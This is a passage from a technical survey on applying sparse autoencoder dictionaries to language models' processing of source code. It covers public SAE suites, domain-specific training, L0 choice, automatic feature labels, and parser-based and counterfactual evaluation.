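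Real dictionaries have gaps of this kind. O'Neill and colleagues cite Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list all the boroughs of London, although its dictionary of 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. A wider dictionary lowers g₀ and so admits rarer directions, but many of the added latents may represent something else. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, point to feature splitting, where one latent in a narrow SAE becomes several more specialised latents in a wide one. They consider it plausible that the sparsity penalty pushes wide SAEs to learn frequent combinations of existing features rather than new features.

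### The public dictionaries

Most researchers who study code use dictionaries that somebody else trained, because training a full set takes a lot of compute and storage. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. The table lists Gemma Scope with three other suites.

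| Suite | Models | Latents per SAE | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 per number in the activation, in the layer 24 SAE discussed below | SlimPajama, a public mixture that includes some code |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7B to 35B | 32,000 to 128,000 | Alibaba's own pretraining text |
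| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 16,000 or 65,000 for the 1.7B model | FineWeb-Edu |

Gemma Scope's successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 family. The last suite in the table is from He and colleagues, who said they would release the weights in the months after their paper.

Neither Lieberum and colleagues nor *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, states what share of the training text was code. Lieberum and colleagues say only that Gemma 1's data was predominantly English. The calculation above therefore can't be done with real numbers. If a search of Gemma Scope finds no latent for a construct, the training text may have contained too little code, or the model may not represent the construct.

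None of these five suites covers a model specialised in code, such as Qwen2.5-Coder, StarCoder2 or DeepSeek-Coder. The models they cover are also very different from the ones most programmers now use. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. The largest model in any of the four suites in the table has 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. The leading commercial coding assistants are newer, and their developers don't publish the weights, so outside researchers cannot collect the activations that an SAE needs.

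A dictionary may also come from an earlier training stage than the model being studied. Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant through further training, which for coding assistants includes practice on programming tasks. Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope mainly provide dictionaries for base models, with one exception in each (Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3.5-27B). A base model's dictionary may still work reasonably well on the assistant, but it would lack any features the model acquired during the extra training.

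### How well general dictionaries handle code

Developers mostly measure their SAEs' reconstruction on text like the training text, and independent tests can do the same. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) re-tests the released SAEs of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma Scope on several subsets of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and measured how much prediction loss rose on each. The dictionaries did best on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of generated exercises, possibly because the text is so formulaic. They did worst on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, which Lieberum and colleagues attribute to the mostly English training data. Their discussion doesn't mention code.

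Code resembles both extremes. It is formulaic, like the exercises, and it is probably a small part of the training text, like French or Polish. Which property matters more probably depends on the construct. A dictionary may do well on the closing brackets and semicolons that make up much of a Java file and badly on an unusual type annotation. An average over all code tokens would hide this difference, so reporting the rise in loss separately for each type of syntax node would be more useful.

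Variance explained can also overstate how well a general dictionary captures differences within code, because the score depends on the average used as the baseline. Suppose that all code activations share an offset from the average of all text, with a squared length of 4, and that they vary around their own average with a variance of 2. An SAE that reconstructs the offset and half of the remaining variation leaves an error of 1. It explains 1 − 1/6, or 83%, of the variance around the average of all text, but only 1 − 1/2, or 50%, of the variance around the average of code. The first figure is higher because it includes the offset, which distinguishes code from other text but not one piece of code from another.

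Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope without activations from the markers for the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* excludes extremely large activations, which appear most often at the first token of a sequence. Anyone who cuts source files into pieces and scores every token will therefore include activations that the SAE was not trained to reconstruct. The Qwen team did not publish its exact threshold, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size.

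Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of residual stream SAEs rises steeply over the first few tokens, then more slowly before it levels off. They measured sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the Wikipedia tests used 128. Many source files are longer than either, and tokens late in a file are the most likely to depend on distant definitions.

The Qwen team's own analysis offers indirect evidence that a general dictionary contains some latents for code. They passed the problems of eight benchmarks through a model, recorded which latents were active at the last token of each problem, and pooled these into one set F for each benchmark. The overlap of benchmark A with benchmark B is

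|F(A) ∩ F(B)| / |F(A)|

Of the latents for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 63% also appeared for the harder MATH benchmark, but only 10% of the MATH latents appeared for GSM8K. Three programming benchmarks, MBPP, EvalPlus and MultiPL-E, formed a tight cluster.

A tight cluster of programming benchmarks is weak evidence that the dictionary represents code in detail. EvalPlus and MultiPL-E were built partly from the same problems as MBPP, so they were likely to overlap anyway. A dictionary with only a few latents for code could also produce a tight cluster, because all programming problems would have to share those latents.

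SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, includes a task of classifying texts by programming language. A good score would show that latents separate the languages, which is much easier than representing their grammar. One latent for `#include` and another for `def` would distinguish most C files from most Python files, even if no latent represented nesting or types. O'Neill and colleagues raise a similar objection to another SAEBench test, which looks for general latents that fail to activate because more specific ones have taken over part of their function. The test uses features such as the first letter of a word, which they consider uninformative about a specialised field.

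### Training a dictionary on one domain

The most direct remedy is to train a dictionary only on data from the target domain, so that constructs from other kinds of text don't compete for latents. O'Neill and colleagues tried this with medicine. Neither their test nor the two other approaches described below used code, so they offer methods to try on programming languages but not evidence that the methods work there.

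They combined six medical datasets into about 195,000 exam questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained seven sizes for the 9B model, from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope on the share of variance explained, the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and the content of the latents.

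The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity and harmed the model's predictions less. They were trained on 49 million tokens, between 80 and 330 times fewer than Gemma Scope used. Their latents were also more specialised, including ones for infectious mononucleosis, femur injuries and the hair cells of the ear. The Gemma Scope latents that the researchers list for the same text include ones for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

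An automatic procedure had a language model describe each latent and then tested whether the description predicted where the latent fires. The listed latents from both dictionaries scored above 0.9 out of 1, so the general ones were also clear and coherent, but they represented common words, which are of little use to somebody studying diagnosis. A similar dictionary for code would have excellent latents for `the` in comments and for English words inside names.

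O'Neill and colleagues also examined what each dictionary failed to reconstruct by fitting a linear map from the activation x to the error x − x̂. If the map predicts the error well, the error contains directions that the SAE could have learned but didn't. The medical dictionaries' errors were smaller and harder to predict linearly. The test needs no labels, so a researcher could run it on the code tokens of any public dictionary to estimate how much is missing before training a new one.

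Code may not show as large a gain as medical text did. The medical examples all had the same layout, and 183,000 of them came from one collection of multiple-choice questions. An SAE can improve its score on such text by learning the layout. The researchers also trained on nearly all of the 50 million tokens, which left little unseen text for a test. Code has its own repeated material, such as licence notices, import lists and generated files, and by the frequency rule these would take latents from rarer constructs. Removing duplicates before training is therefore probably more important for a code dictionary than for a general one.

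### Adding a second SAE for the error

A domain dictionary has its own latents, so labels and findings from the general dictionary do not apply to it. SAE Boost, a four-step method from *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), keeps the general dictionary and adds to it.

1. Freeze the general SAE and run it on text from the new domain.
2. Compute its error at each token, e = x − x̂.
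3. Train a small second SAE that reads x and predicts e.
4. Add the two outputs when using the dictionary, so that the reconstruction becomes x̂ + ê.

The second SAE has no decoder offset, so it adds nothing at tokens where none of its latents fire. In the experiments it had 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token. The researchers trained it on 1 billion tokens from each domain and applied it to a dictionary they had trained for Qwen2.5-7B and to one from Llama Scope.

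| Domain | Qwen2.5-7B: variance explained before | after | Llama 3.1 8B: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

The Qwen dictionary was trained on FineWeb-Edu and explained 0.719 of the variance on that kind of text, so it explained much less on Russian text. Adding 1,024 latents closed the gap and lowered Qwen's loss on Russian text, with the reconstruction in place, from 4.716 to 2.060. On general text, adding any one of the second SAEs changed variance explained and loss by less than 1%.

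The results also show that a domain's distance from the training text matters more than the domain itself. The general dictionary was already nearly as good on United Nations debates, which are English prose, as on its own training text. It is not known whether code would behave more like the debates or more like Russian, and the answer may differ between a dictionary trained on FineWeb-Edu and one whose training text included code repositories.

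Koriagin and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones on the debates, using the Qwen dictionary.

| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, debates | Active latents per token, debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Boost | 0.719 | 0.774 | 61 |
| 1,024 new latents, random start | 0.716 | 0.774 | 64 |
| 1,024 new latents, copied from the most active | 0.714 | 0.770 | 64 |
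| 1,024 latents taken from a retrained SAE | 0.719 | 0.703 | 57 |
| Retraining the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 | 50 |

SAE Boost has only a small advantage over adding randomly initialised latents. It gets the same score on the debates with three fewer active latents, and scores 0.003 higher on general text. Retraining the whole SAE did far better on the debates and used the fewest latents, but it ruined the dictionary for general text. A researcher who works only on code would have little reason to mind that loss. SAE Boost makes more sense for comparing code with prose, because it leaves the original latents unchanged.

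The second SAE's latents need careful interpretation, however, because they are trained on the general dictionary's reconstruction error rather than the activation. Suppose a model represents comprehensions by the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the general dictionary has a broad latent in the direction (1, 0). On a comprehension of strength 1, the broad latent fires at 0.6 and reconstructs (0.6, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0.8). The second SAE then learns the direction (0, 1). This completes the reconstruction, but its cosine similarity with the model's direction is only 0.8. Steering with it would add only part of what the model uses to represent a comprehension.

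This also weakens one of the arguments for the method. Koriagin and colleagues found that SAE Boost's new latents resemble existing ones less than the other methods' new latents do, and took this as a sign of novel information. In the example, the learned direction has zero similarity with the broad latent, while the model's own direction has a similarity of 0.6. Training on the error can therefore produce low similarity even when the underlying feature overlaps with a latent already in the dictionary.

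### Why a better copy may not mean better latents

The studies of medicine and of SAE Boost rely heavily on variance explained. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether latents separate meanings. Its benchmark, PS-Eval, contains 1,112 pairs of English sentences that share a word. In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. In the other half, its meaning differs, as when "space" means the universe in one sentence and a gap between teeth in the other. For each pair, the benchmark checks whether the most active latent at the word is the same in both sentences.

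Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that also have the same meaning. Recall is the share of pairs with the same meaning that also have the same top latent. On the combined score, plain ReLU came first, JumpReLU second and TopK last, even though researchers had developed JumpReLU and TopK to get better reconstruction from fewer active latents. These experiments used GPT-2 Small, so the order may differ in larger models, but they show that better reconstruction does not guarantee better separation of meanings.

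Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs by default on in-domain text, from the same source as the test sentences, and also set up open-domain training on RedPajama, a general mixture. A domain dictionary and a general dictionary differ in the same way, and their two measures suggest how this difference might affect code. The Python word `in` has one role in `for x in xs` and another in `if x in xs`, and a parser can label every occurrence. Suppose a test has 50 pairs of occurrences with the same role and 50 with different roles, and two dictionaries produce these made-up counts.

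| Dictionary | Same top latent, same role | Same top latent, different role | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 90% |
| Domain | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 86% | 60% |

The domain dictionary rarely confuses loops with membership tests, but it splits each role into several latents, perhaps one for loops over files and another for loops over numbers. Its latents therefore have higher precision and lower recall than the general dictionary's. Someone who wants a single latent for loops might prefer the general dictionary, while someone studying how loops differ from membership tests needs the domain dictionary. Variance explained would not reveal this trade-off, so an evaluation of a code dictionary should report both precision and recall.

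### The number of active latents

Training text also affects L0, the number of latents that should be active at each token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, close to the number of features active in the model, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice between activations that are easier to read, with fewer active latents, and more accurate reconstructions, with more.

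A low L0 can make a single latent mix two separate properties. Suppose that a model represents the keyword `await` and the property of being inside a loop by two perpendicular vectors of length 1, that a fifth of all `await` tokens are inside a loop, and that the SAE can use only one latent per token. A latent that points along the `await` direction reconstructs the tokens outside loops perfectly and leaves an error of 1 on those inside, so the average error is 0.20. Tilting the latent about 13 degrees towards the loop direction raises the error outside loops to 0.05 but lowers the error inside them to 0.55. The average falls to 0.15, so training moves the latent towards this tilt. Some tilt lowers the average error whenever the two properties occur together, however rarely.

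Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data where they knew the true features. One experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, yet the SAE reconstructed the data better than one that used the true directions at the same L0, with an average squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

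In the artificial data, a low L0 also mixed features that tended not to occur together, putting a negative amount of one into the latent for the other. In code, a latent for Python's `def` could contain a negative amount of Java's `public`. Steering with that latent would push the model away from Java as well as towards a function definition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures explain some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

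Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used classification performance as a proxy. They trained SAEs with many values of L0 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and measured how well small sets of latents could classify text in over 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public dictionaries use a much lower L0. Qwen-Scope uses 50 or 100, and the dictionary that Koriagin and colleagues trained for Qwen uses 50. However, the best value for Qwen models may not be 200.

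The experiments behind this figure used the Pile as a whole, so they don't show whether code needs a different number, though there are reasons to expect that it does. A merged token such as `):↵` may need several latents, and a variable name may carry a type, a scope and a role as well as its English meaning. Other tokens, such as indentation spaces, may carry much less information than an English word. The average could be higher or lower than for prose, and the spread between tokens is probably wider.

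Results from one dictionary suggest that the number of active latents per token depends on the text. The Qwen dictionary of Koriagin and colleagues had 50 on general text, 47 on chemistry, and 56 or 57 on the debates and on Russian. Sparsity therefore varied by domain even though the thresholds were fixed, but these counts may not be how many latents should have fired.

An L0 chosen for a mixture of data will mainly suit the most common type of data in it. If prose needed 150 active latents and code needed 250, a mixture with 5% code would need 155 on average. An SAE with that L0 would be nearly right for prose but far too sparse for code, so it would mix features mainly on code. TopK makes this worse because it activates the same number of latents for every token. JumpReLU lets the number vary, and in the experiments on Gemma 2 2B it also performed much better than a batch version of TopK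 when L0 was too high.

One way to choose L0 for a code dictionary is to train several SAEs with different values and compare how similar the decoder directions are within each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose averaging |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents. Latents that share mixed-in features point in more similar directions, so a high average is a sign of mixing. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B it was nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. For code, classification tasks with labels from a parser can narrow the choice.

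Starting training with an L0 that is too high is safer than starting with one that is too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 on the artificial data and lowered it to the correct 11, the SAE still found the true features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Adapting a very sparse public dictionary to code by training it further with a higher L0 may therefore keep much of the original mixing. SAE Boost would keep all of it, since it never changes the first dictionary.

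## Naming features and checking the names with a parser

The latents of a trained SAE have numbers but no names. A suite such as Gemma Scope has too many latents for people to examine one by one, so researchers usually have a language model name them. For code, a parser can then check whether a name is right.

### Automatic labels and their scores

To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model and its SAE and collect the passages where the latent fires most strongly. They mark the activating tokens and ask a second language model what the passages have in common, then use its answer as the automatic label. To score the label, they give it to a language model with some new text, and the model predicts where the latent fires. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three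 forms of this test.

- In simulation, the model predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain an activating token.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the model judges whether these are the tokens on which the latent fires.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Heap and colleagues mainly use fuzzing, whose scores correlate with simulation scores. They summarise the judgements as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

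A label can score well on these tests and still be far too broad for code. Suppose a latent fires only on the keyword `for`, but its label is "Python code". A detection test has 50 passages with Python `for` loops, where the latent fires, and 50 random passages, 3 of which contain Python without `for`. Predictions based on the label are correct for all 50 loop passages and 47 of the random ones, so the label is 97% accurate. The predictions are wrong only for Python without `for`, which a general text mixture rarely contains.

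Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label. Selected activating examples are weak evidence, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples are moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, which resemble the positives but lack the property, and a description that distinguishes the latent from similar ones. For a loop latent, hard negatives include the word `for` in a comment and the `for` in a list comprehension.

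Labelling models also tend to describe code in terms used for prose. Heap and colleagues give an example from Pythia-6.9B, where one latent activates most strongly on part of the name JDK6, a garbled symbol in a geometry text and the Python fragment `.path.expanduser`. Its label describes punctuation and grammatical elements that separate words or phrases. A reader would struggle to guess from this label where the latent fires in a Python file.

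### The latent labelled "Abstract Syntax Trees"

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists one from layer 3 of Gemma 2 9B that GPT-4o-mini labeled "nodes and structures related to Abstract Syntax Trees (AST) in programming". The label is compatible with at least three kinds of latent, which would activate differently on simple test texts, though someone searching for latents that represent program structure would probably stop at this one.

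| Test text | Latent for talk about syntax trees | Latent for the string "ast" | Latent for a type of tree node |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The parser turns a program into nested nodes." | fires | silent | silent |
| "Astro is short for astronomy." | silent | fires | silent |
| `while n > 0: n -= 1` | silent | silent | fires, if the type occurs here |

The last column has to specify a type of node. Every symbol in a program belongs to some node, so a latent for nodes in general would fire on all code.

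The latent's weights support the middle column. Neuronpedia multiplies the latent's decoder direction by each token's output vector to list the tokens whose scores the latent raises most in the model's output. The top ten are all spellings of "ast" and "astro". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) adds a second list, which multiplies the encoder direction by each token's input vector to estimate which tokens activate the latent. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for input and output, and the encoder and decoder directions in its SAEs are closely aligned, so the two lists should be similar. This latent therefore probably responds to the token "ast". Python's standard module for syntax trees is called `ast`, which may explain GPT-4o-mini's label.

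The string "ast" can't fully explain the latent, though, because the latent fires on 1.126% of tokens, or about one in 89, far more often than "ast" could occur in a general text mixture. It must also fire on many other tokens, probably weakly, that neither the label nor the list of promoted tokens describes. Running the model on texts like those in the table would largely settle what the latent responds to.

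### Scoring latents against node types

A parser allows a stricter test of a feature's name because it can supply the correct label for every token in a file. Tree-sitter, a widely used parser, has grammars for more than 100 languages and tolerates errors in the code, according to *Codebase-Memory* (2026). Because the nodes of a syntax tree are nested, a token can have several correct labels at once. For example, `for` may be a keyword, part of a loop header and part of a function body.

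The test has four steps.

1. Divide the repositories into a selection set and a test set.
2. Parse every file and give each token the types of the nodes that contain it, using the links between tokens and tree nodes.
3. On the selection set, choose the latent that best matches each node type, along with the threshold above which it counts as firing.
4. Keep both choices fixed and calculate the scores on the test set.

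Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on the node type. Recall is the share of the node type's tokens on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a latent fires on 200 tokens, 180 of them in loop headers, and the files contain 600 loop-header tokens. Its precision is 180/200 = 0.90, its recall is 180/600 = 0.30 and its F1 is 0.45. An automatic label based on the strongest examples would probably be "loop headers", and almost all of those examples would fit it, but the label would not show that the latent does not fire on 70% of loop-header tokens.

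The threshold strongly affects these numbers. Suppose the latent in the example had a threshold of 3 and the same files gave the following counts at lower thresholds.

| Threshold | Tokens above it | Of these, in headers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1,400 | 420 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Choosing the threshold on the test files would inflate the score, and choosing the latent on them would inflate it more. A dictionary of 16,000 latents and a grammar with 100 node types make 1.6 million pairs, so some will match well by luck. The data should be split by repository because files from one project share names, conventions and copied code. If it were split by file, a latent that fires on a loop pattern common in one project could look like a general loop latent.

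*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the closest published study to this test, although its labels are variable roles, not node types. Roles include stepping through a predictable sequence, accumulating values and keeping the best value found so far. The researchers wrote rules that recognise eleven roles from a program's syntax, control flow and data flow, and applied them to 126,926 files in five languages. They kept copies and near-copies of a file on the same side of each split but didn't hold out whole repositories.

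Labels of this kind are less reliable than node types, which follow directly from the grammar if the code parses. Vasson and colleagues compared their rules with human judgements on 660 variables and found a precision of 0.855 and a recall of 0.678. A latent that tracked roles perfectly would therefore seem to make many mistakes when scored against these labels.

Recall can be low because the latent tracks something narrower than the node type. If all 180 correct firings in the example were in headers that use `range`, and those headers contained 200 tokens in total, the F1 for this narrower description would be 0.90. Recall can also depend on the sparsity of the SAE. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested latents on recognising the first letter of a word and found high precision with low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. A loop latent with a recall of 0.30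 may therefore belong to a dictionary that is too sparse, with other latents firing on the remaining headers.

A third cause is that the parser uses the whole file, whereas most language models process each token using only the text up to that point. After `x = (a`, the bracket may open a tuple or just group an expression, depending on whether a comma follows. To measure how much position matters, Vasson and colleagues tested whether probes at one of the layers they studied could distinguish a variable from an edited version with a different role. Probes on the variable's own token were right 49.5% to 59.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 79.0% to 91.5% for probes at the end of the statement. A fair test should therefore leave out labels that depend on later text, or read the latent at a later token.

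A written rule can also replace the language model that predicts activations from a label. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) used handwritten rules for artificial grammars that a labelling model might not know. Each rule was based on manual inspection of a latent, and its predictions were correlated with the latent's real activations. The correlation was 0.972 for a rule that predicts activation when one more expression is needed to complete the sequence. Unlike precision and recall at a fixed threshold, correlation takes into account how strongly the latent activates.

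### What a score has to beat

An F1 of 0.45 is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of a latent that fires on every token. If a fraction p of all tokens belongs to a node type, that latent has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This is 0.57 if names make up 40% of the tokens, which is higher than the loop latent's score, but 0.06 if loop headers make up 3%. Scores for different node types are therefore not comparable without a baseline for each.

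The most important baseline for code is a rule that uses only the token itself. Suppose the 600 header tokens come from 100 `for` loops, and such a rule fires on three words wherever they occur.

| Token | Occurrences | In loop headers |
|---|---|---|
| `for` | 120 | 100 |
| `in` | 150 | 100 |
| `range` | 50 | 40 |
| Total | 320 | 240 |

The rule has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.52, so it beats the latent at the latent's original threshold without using a language model. Adding a token to the rule raises F1 whenever the share of the token's occurrences inside headers is more than half the current F1. One can therefore find the best rule of this kind by sorting the vocabulary by this share, highest first, and adding tokens until the share drops below half the current F1. The token list should be chosen on the selection set, as the latent's threshold is.

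Many latents may do little more than detect a particular token. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) predicted which input tokens would activate each latent and found that 76% of latents could each be activated by a single token. In code, keywords and punctuation almost determine some node types, so a latent that detects one token can easily get an excellent score for those types. For example, a latent with an F1 of 0.99 for `while` keywords shows only that the SAE can recognise the word.

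Single neurons are a second baseline. Each neuron goes through the same search for a node type and threshold, and the search should include thresholds below zero because some neurons' activations can be negative. A dictionary usually has more latents than the layer has neurons, and so more chances to match by luck. It is therefore fairer to compare the neurons with an equal number of randomly chosen latents. If the best neuron does as well as the best latent, the dictionary adds nothing for that node type.

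A probe on the raw activations measures how much information they contain. Probes can recover much of the syntax. *DeepCodeProbe* (2024) describes AST-Probe, which converts a syntax tree into a list of numbers and labels from which the tree can be rebuilt, then predicts this list from a model's activations. If the probe scores high but every latent scores low, the information is in the activations but no single latent isolates it.

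Vasson and colleagues found this for variable roles. They paired variables that had a role with similar variables that lacked it, and tested five models at four layers each. They measured average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and is 0.50 for a constant guess on these balanced pairs. Probes on the activations averaged 0.90, and the best single latents averaged 0.72. For the role of keeping the best value so far, the latents scored 0.75, while a simple classifier that saw only short runs of characters in the preceding code scored 0.90. Probes that combined 64 latents closed much of the gap, so the dictionaries contained much of the information but spread it over many latents.

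### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

A last comparison uses a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing about language or code. If an SAE trained on this model scores as well as one trained on a real model, the score is poor evidence of learned features. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then scored automatic labels for 100 latents from each SAE. Another control gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

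The fuzzing results for the random copies of Pythia-6.9B overlapped with those for the trained model, and only the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger for small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that automatic scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

The labels make the overlap less surprising. In one random model, a latent's strongest activations were on the word "small", and its label described adjectives of size and the things they apply to. Another latent's strongest activations were on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the town of Starkville, and its label described people or entities with authority over something. A random transformer still gives each token a consistent vector and passes it from layer to layer, which is enough for an SAE to learn latents for single tokens. The labelling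 model gives these latents overly abstract descriptions, which still score well because a single token is easy to predict.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder directions were fixed at random values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A third fixed the encoder directions. They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on standard measures.

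| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits of the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each baseline still trains part of the SAE, so the baselines aren't purely random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a learned direction. Even so, a difference of 0.03 in the label score is too small to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful directions.

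No published study seems to have compared node-type scores between trained and random code models. A random model would probably do well on keywords and badly on anything that depends on context, such as whether a closing bracket ends a call or a parameter list. Heap and colleagues cite chess research in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Like the chess properties, some node types depend on context, and these may separate trained from random models better than automatic labels do.

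Heap and colleagues also suggest measuring how a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If a share pₜ of the total falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires only on `for` has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on `for`, `while`, `do` and `until` has an entropy of 2. In the trained Pythia models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and an accurate label. In the random models, entropy tended to stay low. A latent with high F1 and high entropy is therefore a better candidate for a grammatical feature than one with high F1 alone.

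### Testing latents with edited code

The strongest test changes either the words or the structure and keeps the other fixed. *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of minimally different sentences. Programs are easier to edit this way because a parser can confirm which structure changed and a test suite can catch many accidental changes in behaviour.

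The simplest way to test a feature's name is to insert words into unrelated text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took latents that fired more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the latents. The researchers then had a language model look for counterexamples to the rest, and no latent that they examined met all their criteria for a reasoning feature.

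They also explain why sparsity could favour such latents. Suppose an activation has a strength of 1 along the direction for a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and 0.1 along each of 100 directions that vary with the content. The two parts have the same total length. If the directions are perpendicular and the L1 penalty is λ = 0.4, the best sparse code lowers every strength by 0.2 and sets negative results to zero. This leaves the cue at 0.8 and removes the content. The same could happen with loops, where the keyword stays the same but the body varies.

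In code, the equivalent of token insertion is putting `for` in a comment or string, where it has no grammatical role. Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop tests the opposite case, where the loop remains but the token `for` is gone.

```
for i in range(n):
    total += i
```

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    total += i
    i += 1
```

Both versions add the numbers from 0 to n − 1, but they are not equivalent in every program. After the `while` loop, `i` equals n, whereas after the `for` loop it equals n − 1. A `continue` statement in the body would skip the last line of the `while` version and could make it run forever. An automatic rewriting tool has to check for these cases.

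The two edits together separate latents that would get similar scores on ordinary code.

| What the latent tracks | `for` in a comment | `for` loop rewritten as `while` |
|---|---|---|
| The word `for` | fires | stops firing |
| The header of a `for` statement | silent | stops firing |
| The header of any loop | silent | keeps firing |

Reordering independent statements tests whether a latent depends on position or on neighbouring words. Two statements are independent if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. For example, `a = f(x)` and `b = g(y)` are not independent if both functions print something or modify the same list. After independent statements are swapped, a latent for assignments should still fire on both. In a model that reads from left to right, the swap cannot change activations on earlier tokens, so only tokens from the first swapped statement onward are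 informative.

Renaming a variable throughout a program leaves the syntax tree's shape and node types unchanged, so a latent for assignments should keep firing when `total` becomes `result`, whereas a latent for the word "total" should stop. But renaming can change how the tokenizer splits the code, which affected models' answers in the TokDrift experiments. If `sortedLst` becomes `x`, three tokens may become one, and a change in the latent could come from the split rather than the meaning. The new name should therefore have as many tokens as the old one and merge with neighbouring brackets in the same way.

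Even with a matching split, a latent that responds more weakly after renaming may still recognise more than spelling. Programmers choose names that describe what a variable does, so replacing `best` with `v7` also removes evidence that the model may use. Vasson and colleagues measured this effect by giving variables neutral names in 100 test pairs for each role. The AUROC of their probes fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to between 0.878 and 0.887, while that of a classifier that saw only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, about chance. The probes therefore relied on much more than the variable's own spelling, although the other names and the comments were left unchanged.

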